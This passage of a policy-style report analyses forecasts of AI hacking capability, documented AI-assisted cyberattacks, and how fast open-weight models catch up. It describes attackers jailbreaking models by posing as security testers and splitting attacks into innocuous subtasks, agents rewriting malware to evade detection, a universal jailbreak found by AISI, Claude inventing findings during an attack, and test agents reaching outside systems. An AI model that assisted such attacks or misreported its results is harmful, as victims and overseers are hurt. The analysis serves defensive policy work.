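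| Question | Forecast | Resolved | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster from an AI cyberattack before 2025 (Metaculus, from May 2023) | 1% | January 2025 | No | Almost none |
| Best Cybench score in 2025 | 62% | End of 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OpenAI rates a model at least Medium for cyber risk | 60% | By April 2025 | Yes | Right side, but cautious |
| OpenAI rates a model at least Medium for autonomy | 65% | By April 2025 | Yes | Right side, but cautious |
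| OpenAI rates a model High for chemical, biological or nuclear risk | 30% | End of 2025 | Yes | Too low |
| Best score on OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | End of 2025 | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | End of 2025 | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Best score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | End of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Best score on RE-Bench (AI research) | 1.1 | End of 2025 | 1.13 | Almost none |

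Forecasters' largest miss among the four benchmarks scored in percentages was on Cybench. They were nearly exact on two benchmarks and too high on another, so the survey as a whole does not show that they always underestimate AI. On OpenAI's three risk ratings, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, but these results give no reason to rely on the crowd's exact probabilities.

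Forecasts about a developer's own risk ratings can also become impossible to resolve if the developer changes the rating system. OpenAI replaced its system in April 2025 and dropped persuasion as a category, so nobody could resolve the survey's question about persuasion. Binksmith and colleagues expected the change to leave the question on biological risk unresolved too, but Epoch AI later resolved it as yes.

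Many forecasts are too vague for such a table. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) predicts that within 18 to 36 months more attackers will be able to run multi-step campaigns. This is plausible, but the paper gives no probability or number of attackers, so almost any outcome would fit. The State of AI Report predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN, and later graded its own prediction as partly correct.

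Other forecasts are precise but come too late or from too few people. The latest Metaculus estimate for *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* was 82.6%, which was almost exactly right. But Metaculus users can update their forecasts, and anyone who did so in December could have copied the published score. Only three people contributed to the 19% forecast for Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role...* (2025), and someone would still have to decide what counted as "large-scale" and "important".

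### Forecasts of harm

Cybench scores matter to a government mainly because they may help predict future damage. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried to connect the scores to damage from worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They studied worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as NotPetya, which they estimate did about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

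They argue that the main obstacle for most attackers is developing an "elite exploit", which works without any action by the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely, gains high privileges and affects very widely used software. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked when frontier AI would enable 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months of full-time work.

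The sample was small. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts answered the questions, and 13 superforecasters and 4 experts answered in a second wave that winter. Halstead and Righetti had tested and reworded the questions twice, and they kept their own estimates out of the briefing to avoid influencing the answers.

In the first wave, the median forecast was 2032 among experts and 2030 among superforecasters. The report's summary instead gives 2031 and 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative because of Mythos, though they do not think models have met the condition. No developer had publicly released a Mythos-class model without strong safeguards, and none of the exploits Anthropic described met all four criteria. The closest worked against FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on too few machines to qualify.

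The panel also estimated the risk of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. If AI gave hackers this ability, the median expert put the risk at 41% and the median superforecaster at 15%, each about three times the estimate without it. Nobody can score these conditional forecasts unless the condition is met.

The panel's damage estimates differ more than they should, which is a reason for caution. Expected damage from the first major worm, calculated from the experts' probabilities, was about $2.4 billion a year, with a 90% range from $470 million to $12 billion. When asked directly about all data-destroying worms, the median expert expected $15 billion. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they ought to be closer because a few large attacks should cause most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti found the higher figure implausible. The panel is more useful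 for identifying what would make worms more dangerous than for estimating their cost.

LEAP's panel considered cybercrime more broadly. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Extending the growth from 2022 to 2025 gives about $87 billion, so even the median forecast for rapid progress implies that growth will slow. That may be right, because fast growth seldom lasts, but it is another case of experts predicting less than the trend. Many also expected the losses to be driven by fraud using AI-generated deception, which does not require a model to have hacking skill.

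### Why the record makes forecasters look too slow

People are more likely to write about a surprising miss than about a forecast that came true. The 84 forecasters who answered the Metaculus question on an AI-caused disaster were right, and nothing happened that would give anyone a reason to revisit it. Their forecast was also fairly easy, since such disasters are rare and the question stayed open until the last day of the period it covered.

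A less obvious bias is that the forecasting errors found first are nearly all predictions that were too slow. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain level in 2031, events in 2026 can show that the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2031 has passed. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Researchers then found that existing models had already done so.

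Progress in coding was also faster than forecast. LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder. These errors are large, but if other forecasts overestimated progress by as much, we could not tell yet.

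Forecasts for a fixed date, such as the Cybench forecast, do not have this problem, because they can turn out too high as easily as too low. One such forecast is still open. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026, LEAP's experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, slower than the 4.2 months AISI had calculated from METR's recent data. At AISI's rate, the horizon would reach about six hours by the end of the year.

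### Do developers gain from alarming forecasts?

Developers have a commercial motive to call their models dangerously capable, because doing so also tells customers how good the models are, so some people suspect the warnings are marketing. The warnings can also be hard to check. The estimate attributed to Anthropic's staff, that Mythos's abilities would be broadly available in six to 18 months, does not define "broadly available." If a public model with strong safeguards counts, Anthropic released one in June 2026, two months after the announcement. If the phrase means that any criminal can use the abilities freely, the forecast could still prove right or wrong in 2027.

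But commercial motives can also lead a company to play down a risk. In August 2025 OpenAI wanted to release two open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI further trained one of them to bring out its hacking skill, and found it about as capable as o3 and below the company's High level for cyber risk. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts, a generous standard, but still described the scores as probable lower bounds. A sceptic of alarming results has equal reason to doubt this reassuring one, because a High rating would have made the release much harder to defend.

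Some forecasters in the 2025 survey also misjudged developers' motives, reasonably expecting commercial interest to lead them to hide high Cybench scores. Developers published the scores, so this assumption made the forecasts worse. Outsiders cannot tell which way a company's statements will be wrong just from knowing that it has something to gain.

In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach its High level soon. The survey's respondents, answering slightly earlier, gave only a 30% chance that a model would reach that level by the end of the year. OpenAI's forecast was right, but the confirmation is not fully independent because OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached the level.

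Independent evidence on hacking comes from AISI, a public body that supported Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview and had found strong results before the company made it. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that in AISI's February 2026 evaluation, the best models could solve nearly all medium-to-hard puzzles and a substantial share of the hardest ones. Anyone who distrusted Anthropic could have reached a similar view of the trend from AISI's data.

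Outside tests can also be wrong, often because they underestimate a model's capabilities. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, notes in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) that many teams had reported poor results for a model before later teams got much better results from it. Palisade therefore organised competitions in which different teams tried to get the best hacking performance from AI. If an outsider cannot reproduce a developer's result, the developer may have exaggerated, or the outsider may not have tried hard enough.

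Some of Anthropic's most striking claims still lack independent confirmation. The company says that Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Halstead and Righetti point out that Anthropic reported Mythos's results itself, and that expert teams produced them with very large computing budgets. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a moderately skilled criminal could do.

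The objection about motive is a good reason to give independent testers access, but it does not justify dismissing a warning before they have tested the model. On the evidence so far, developers' claims about what their models can do in tests deserve more trust than their predictions about when criminals will have the same abilities. Security firms are not neutral either. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan it was naive to assume that others could not replicate Mythos's results very soon, but his company may benefit when customers are worried.

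### Planning with forecasts that may be wrong by years

A planner who treats a median date as a deadline will have too little time if progress is faster than expected. On Cybench, models took about half the time the crowd expected. If the elite-exploit forecasts are off by the same factor, the time from January 2026 is halved. The mid-2031 date then moves to roughly autumn 2028, and the superforecasters' 2029 date moves to roughly autumn 2027. A range from 2027 to the early 2030s describes what the panel knew more fairly than a single date. Even 2027 is not a safe lower limit, because the forecasts in biology and coding missed by more.

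A government cannot use such a wide range to decide when to begin an expensive measure, so it also needs triggers, which are observable events that start a measure regardless of the forecast date. Suppose a government had decided in January 2026 to start emergency patching plans once an AI produced an exploit that met three of the four elite criteria. It would have started them in April 2026, when Anthropic reported the FreeBSD exploit and the experts' median date was still five years away.

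This example benefits from hindsight. A trigger that depends on a developer's own report would also need a quick independent check, and it must come early enough to leave time to prepare the measure it starts. If a measure takes a year to prepare, waiting until an AI meets all four criteria would leave defenders exposed for that year. Cheap measures can have sensitive triggers, because a false alarm costs little. For expensive measures, a government could start the slow parts, such as hiring and procurement, at an early sign and commit the rest of the money after independent tests confirm that sign.

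## What recorded attacks show about capability in use

Attackers used AI to break into real organisations in 2025 and 2026, so at least some of the skill that models show in tests is also available in practice. It is harder to say how much of that skill is available, or how long after the tests, because most accounts come from organisations that saw only part of what happened.

### Who records attacks, and what they miss

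AI developers are among the few who can read what an attacker asked a model to do, but they see only their own models and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which the company picked because they were notable and novel rather than typical.

Security firms that investigate break-ins see the victim's network. They can often work out how the attacker got in, but not whether a person or a model issued the commands. Governments hear from many victims but tend to comment early and publish little evidence. Victims know the most about the damage but have good reasons to keep quiet.

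The largest set of cases comes from the developer Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 69% of the accounts had asked Claude for help building tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network), the skill that AISI's ranges mainly test.

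The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact, so an account can score well above zero without a known victim. Verizon's 2026 data breach report includes some of these results, so it does not independently confirm them.

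### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

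The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

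Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of the company's examples, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. Anthropic inferred the percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and did not publish a count of tasks. The figure measures the amount of work, not its importance, so choosing a target counts as a single decision even though the rest of the attack depends on it.

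There are other reasons for caution. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic did not name any victims or publish technical traces that other defenders could search for, as it later did for several cases in its September 2026 report. It also used the case to argue that defenders need models like Claude. On the other hand, Anthropic admitted that spies had used its product for some time before it noticed, which could hurt its reputation.

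In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) accept the campaign as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale. They add that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source. The novelty lay in how the attackers coordinated the tools and how many targets they could handle.

Anthropic linked the campaign to tests in which cyber capability had doubled in six months. But it detected the campaign almost seven months before AISI reported that any model had completed one of its ranges. The spies could step in for important decisions, and with 30 targets, the campaign could succeed even if most attempts failed. A government that waited for a model to complete a range before taking AI-run attacks seriously would have been too late for this one.

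### State and criminal attacks in 2026

Anthropic's later cases suggest that the same way of working spread quickly. One group, which the company links to the Russian espionage actor Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Whenever a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. The group took mail from at least eight organisations. In July 2026, Microsoft separately described the group's method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi, which supports part of Anthropic's account.

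Criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work.

In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. One person was now able to use a method first seen in a well-funded state operation six to eight months earlier. This delay is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic may have missed earlier use by states or individuals.

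None of these attackers used Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, and the company says it found no malicious cyber activity on either. Customers had access to Fable for only part of the period, and both models had extra safeguards. The cases therefore show what attackers did with the ordinary models of the time. We can't use them to estimate how long it takes attackers to gain Mythos-level skill.

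### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

The attacks that caused the most alarm in late 2026 involved ARTEX, an open-source program that lets AI agents run a break-in with little human help. It relies on whichever AI model the user connects. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI notice of 13 November described in *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026). The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

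The FBI found that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives results for three of the campaigns. The table adds the 2025 espionage campaign for comparison.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" compromised |
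| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 | At least 9 compromised |
| Customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier | More than 2,250 | At least 162 compromised |
| A gang in South Korea, seven suspects arrested | More than 90 | About 8.2 million records stolen |

Accounts of the ConnectWise attack differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the attackers gained access to all 2,250 customer environments, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports attempted sign-ins. The second account fits better with the security firm Huntress's count of 162 confirmed cases. Treating all 2,250 environments as victims would overstate the damage almost fourteenfold.

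ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says this is because the models are capable and cheap, and do not visibly resist when the user calls the attack a security test. This weakens the link between frontier test scores and harm. The autumn attacks depended on somebody packaging cheap models into a convenient tool, and abuse began within weeks once the tool existed. A forecast of the best model's skill would not have predicted when somebody would build that tool.

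### The European Commission and the Department for Work and Pensions

The European Commission was one of the victims. Thomas Regnier, who had warned in June of a new wave of models, confirmed on 19 November that attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool against the Commission's systems. According to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), he did not name the tool or the attackers. Politico reported that CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions, had identified ARTEX. The disruption lasted around ten days and mainly affected staff applications. The Commission had found no breach affecting its staff as a whole.

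Much less is known about the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. The department detected an incident on the night of 26 November 2026 and took systems offline. Two days later, it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Payments continued, and the department had no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

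The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government did not identify the tools or methods, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Nobody had publicly named the attackers by early December.

Burnham may well have been right. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, so an attack in late November had a fair chance of being one of them. But that inference rests only on how common such attacks had become, without any evidence from the DWP's systems. He was also speaking four days after the discovery, and used the incident to support his call for human control of AI. For now, although the attack itself is well evidenced, the case is weak evidence of what AI can do.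 Even if investigators confirm that the attackers used AI, they would still have to show whether it found the way in or only saved the attackers a little time.

News reports also tend to group unrelated incidents together. Several mention the attacks on supermarket refrigerators that autumn alongside those on the Commission and the DWP. But The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* notes that nobody had conclusively established what caused the Belgian refrigerator failures or confirmed a link to the French ones. Without that evidence, the refrigerator failures should not be counted as AI attacks.

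### Incidents before release

In 2026 several developers, including OpenAI and Meta, disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside systems during tests. Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about models "going rogue". They blame the people who ran OpenAI's test for reducing the safeguards and failing to isolate the system properly.

These incidents are unusual evidence because they involved real organisations instead of simulated ones, so one common objection to test results does not apply to them. However, none involved a criminal who had to get round a product's safeguards, so they do not show what such a person could do. For governments, the main point is that some risk exists before a model is released.

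Outsiders also want access before release. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. All of his attempts to reach it failed, but he stole other companies' keys to AI services.

### How quickly attackers use a newly disclosed flaw

If AI were making attackers faster, the time they take to exploit a flaw after it becomes public should shrink. Attackers do move quickly. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reports that from January to June 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed of flaws with public demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release. Two Chinese groups attacked one critical flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure.

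The 88% figure covers only flaws with published demonstration code, which spares attackers much of the work. The delay is also counted from the day the code appeared. If a vendor disclosed a flaw in January, a researcher published code in March and attackers used it the next day, the delay would count as one day.

Nobody can say how much of this speed is due to AI, because that would require comparing similar flaws exploited with and without it, and investigators often cannot tell whether an attack used AI. Criminals were already racing to exploit new flaws before they had AI. Verizon's 2025 report, which Koch cites and which was published months before the espionage campaign, found a 34% rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike expects frontier AI to shorten the delay further, but that forecast does not measure AI's effect so far.

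This kind of data also misses many AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC found in its 24 November advice that tools like ARTEX mostly rely on default or leaked passwords, weak programming interfaces and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A leaked password has no disclosure date, so an attack that uses one cannot affect the average time from disclosure to exploitation.

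### Are attackers doing anything new?

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, thinks AI is mainly exposing old failures. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, he blames "years of technical debt" and organisations that never put basic protections in place. The NCSC's annual figures support his view: among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or an attack on a public-facing application or a remote service, all familiar methods. But those figures end on 31 August 2026, so they include almost none of the ARTEX attacks.

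In 2025 the NCSC forecast that until 2027 AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, and would not create new ones. So far this forecast has held up well, and better than most numerical forecasts of hacking scores. It was also easier to get right, because the NCSC did not say how large the increase would be.

Other investigators reached similar conclusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became more productive in late 2025. The security firm Arete concluded from a campaign against FortiGate network devices that AI adds efficiency at scale but does not replace technical skill. Woodward and Rogoyski go further and argue that AI does not yet give attackers access to organisations whose basic security is sound.

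That last claim is now doubtful. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The attack worked against at least four sites, and ordinary patching could not have stopped it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI agents searching security products for flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed some of its findings in its own laboratory, but Anthropic does not report that the group successfully used them against the foreign governments it was probing.

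These cases don't contradict Horne's view, because exploiting an unknown flaw of a familiar type is not a new kind of attack. But the distinction matters little to the owner of a website taken over this way.

Old methods can also do more damage simply because attackers use them more often. The expected number of victims is:

victims = organisations attacked × success rate

Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4.5%. If the group could have attacked only 20 by hand (an invented figure), the same success rate would have given it about one victim. Even if automation had halved that rate, attacking 200 would still have produced four or five. Nobody knows how many organisations the group could have attacked without ARTEX, but the calculation shows that automation can increase the number of victims without any new techniques, so their absence is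 not very reassuring.

Horne does not disagree, and has warned that AI will let attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable". ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* quotes him as seeing "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. The dispute is therefore mostly about what to fix. If the NCSC is right about the methods, basic security still stops most of these attacks, including many run by better models.

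### The delay before anyone knows

Recorded attacks also give a picture that is weeks or months old.

| Attack | Attack detected or known to have begun | AI's role made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About two months |
| Cases in Anthropic's September report | Disrupted December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | Up to nine months |
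| ARTEX campaigns | August 2026 | CERT-EU warning on 5 November, FBI notice on 13 November | About three months |
| European Commission | 22 October 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Four weeks |
| DWP | 26 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Four days, unconfirmed |

The delay in the ARTEX row applies to official warnings, because security researchers and journalists reported some of the attacks earlier. The true delays in the other rows are longer than those listed, because an attack begins before anybody detects it. The case with the shortest delay also has the weakest evidence, as one would expect when officials speak before an investigation is finished.

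Publicly known attacks are probably not a representative sample either. The FBI found that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, and the NCSC noted in March that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Quiet attacks are more likely to be missing from the record, and a skilled group using a strong model would presumably try to avoid detection.

### What a lack of recorded harm can show

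By August 2026 Anthropic had found no attacks that used Mythos-class models. How much this shows depends on how many such attacks there might have been and how likely each was to come to light. If n attacks took place, and each independently had a chance q of being detected, recognised as AI-assisted and made public, then:

P(no public record) = (1 − q)^n

Suppose q, the chance that an attack becomes publicly known, is 5%. After ten attacks there would still be a 60% chance that the public knew of none, but after 100 attacks the chance would be below 1%. The absence of known attacks is therefore good evidence against widespread use but poor evidence against occasional use by a careful state. This calculation treats attacks as independent. In practice, investigators who recognise one attack often find others by the same group, but widespread use would still be more likely to become known than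 occasional use.

Some kinds of harm would be hard to hide. Everybody would notice a worm as damaging as NotPetya, though they might not notice that AI had helped to write it. If no such worm appears, nobody has successfully released one, but a model might still be able to help build one. The people with access may not want to, or safeguards may have stopped those who tried.

Anthropic's finding is stronger evidence than a lack of press reports, because the company can see how customers use its models. But it covers only misuse that the company detected on its own service, which excludes misuse of open-weight models.

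## How quickly rivals and open-weight models catch up

Attackers need only a model that is good enough and that nobody can stop them from using. Lead time therefore ends, at the latest, when somebody publishes an open-weight model with the relevant capability. It can end sooner if criminals steal the original model or get around a commercial model's safeguards. Lead time can be longer than the capability takes to spread only if a credible warning came before the original model.

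### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes how rivals catch up. As chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls. More developers can then afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. But every developer also gets a better model for the same money, which the paper calls the performance effect. As a result, the largest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first.

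A simplified version shows how long a poorer developer must wait. Suppose the leader spent L to reach a capability, another developer can spend only B, and the cost falls by a factor of f each year. Then:

delay in years = ln(L / B) / ln f

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold a year (an invented value), a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can reach it about 20 months after the leader. By then the leader's original budget buys ten times as much, so the leader has probably built a more capable model.

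The delay can be much shorter in practice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost matched GPT-5's general score eight months later, using about a seventh of the compute by Epoch's speculative estimate. The compute needed to reach a given score would have to fall about eighteenfold a year for the formula to give that delay, and better algorithms alone probably cannot explain that. The estimate may be wrong, or DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models, which the formula does not account for.

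It also leaves out publication. Once one developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody else has to pay for the training.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, called the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". She thought that trying to prevent the spread altogether was a poor strategy, and that governments should use the buffer to strengthen their defences. Lead time is counted from a credible warning rather than from the capability's first appearance, but for Mythos Preview the two were probably only weeks apart.

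### Rivals matched Mythos Preview within weeks

AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

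The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the difference between the top two models is within the margin of error. AISI had also given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks earlier that month, so changing the tasks or settings can apparently move a score by more than the gap between the two models. But both scored far above GPT-5.4, which is good evidence that Regnier was right that Mythos was not a one-off.

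The 23 days are the time between two parallel projects becoming public, so they don't show how long a rival needs to catch up. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 long before Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic had already been using Mythos Preview privately.

The short interval still matters to governments because GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available (Willison, 2026). OpenAI relied on safeguards rather than restricted access, and AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but according to Digital Watch, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Nobody outside the company could therefore say how much of the capability behind the 71.4% score a determined customer could use.

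OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed close in cyber capability since. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level on Epoch's index of hacking skill.

Google took longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to the public on 13 October, scored 166 on Epoch's general index, three points below the leaders. That was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. But a company loses its exclusive hold on a capability once one rival matches it, even if the others take longer.

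### How AISI computes the open-weight lag

Open-weight models take longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

1. Give an open-weight model the same tests as earlier closed models, with the same limits. AISI used 70 of its separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks.
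2. Find the leading closed model with a similar score.
3. Subtract that model's release date from the open-weight model's.

On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before DeepSeek's model.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even then, so its lag on this test was longer than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats results from network tests like this one as weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

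AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Repeating the separate tasks with a larger token budget and the full set of 96 tasks did not change which closed models the open ones matched.

Price may matter to attackers as much as the lag. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who switched to DeepSeek could make about 45 times as many attempts for the same money.

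### Other estimates of the lag

Epoch has estimated the lag in both general ability and hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's hacking index, the Cyber ECI.

| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026, separate tasks | Hacking | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | Hacking | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
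| Epoch, earlier average | General | 3 months |
| Epoch, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because analysts measure it on different days. An open-weight model is closest to the frontier on its release day, then falls further behind until the next open-weight model comes out. AISI measures between release dates, which gives the shortest lag. Epoch's hacking estimate seems to count back from October, when the open model may already have been some weeks old.

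The same effect may explain why two of Epoch AI's general figures seem inconsistent. Epoch reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of eight points, but at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months. The gap can also widen suddenly. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general index, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

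Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far a good new open model trails on the day of its release. Defenders can expect a particular closed model to stay unmatched for longer than that.

### Why the lag may not hold after a jump

AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The closed models in its comparison came out no later than February 2026, before those jumps. The measured lag is the time open-weight developers took to reach the February level, and it is weak evidence of how hard the later jumps will be to match.

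On the Cyber ECI, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, a rise of eight points in about a month. If open-weight models improve at a steady pace, their lag behind the frontier will grow by the time they take to gain those eight points, minus the month the frontier took. The lag would stay constant only if open-weight models made an equally sudden jump, which they might do if the advance came from a training method that others could copy quickly.

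Imitation could also become harder if developers withhold their strongest models, because rivals cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot use. The Decoder suggests that this kind of training, called distillation, may help explain why the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed American models on exploits. If distillation accounts for much of the short lag between leading models and their rivals, restricting a model delays imitators as well as attackers.

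### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was an early test of whether open models would follow the April jump. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July.

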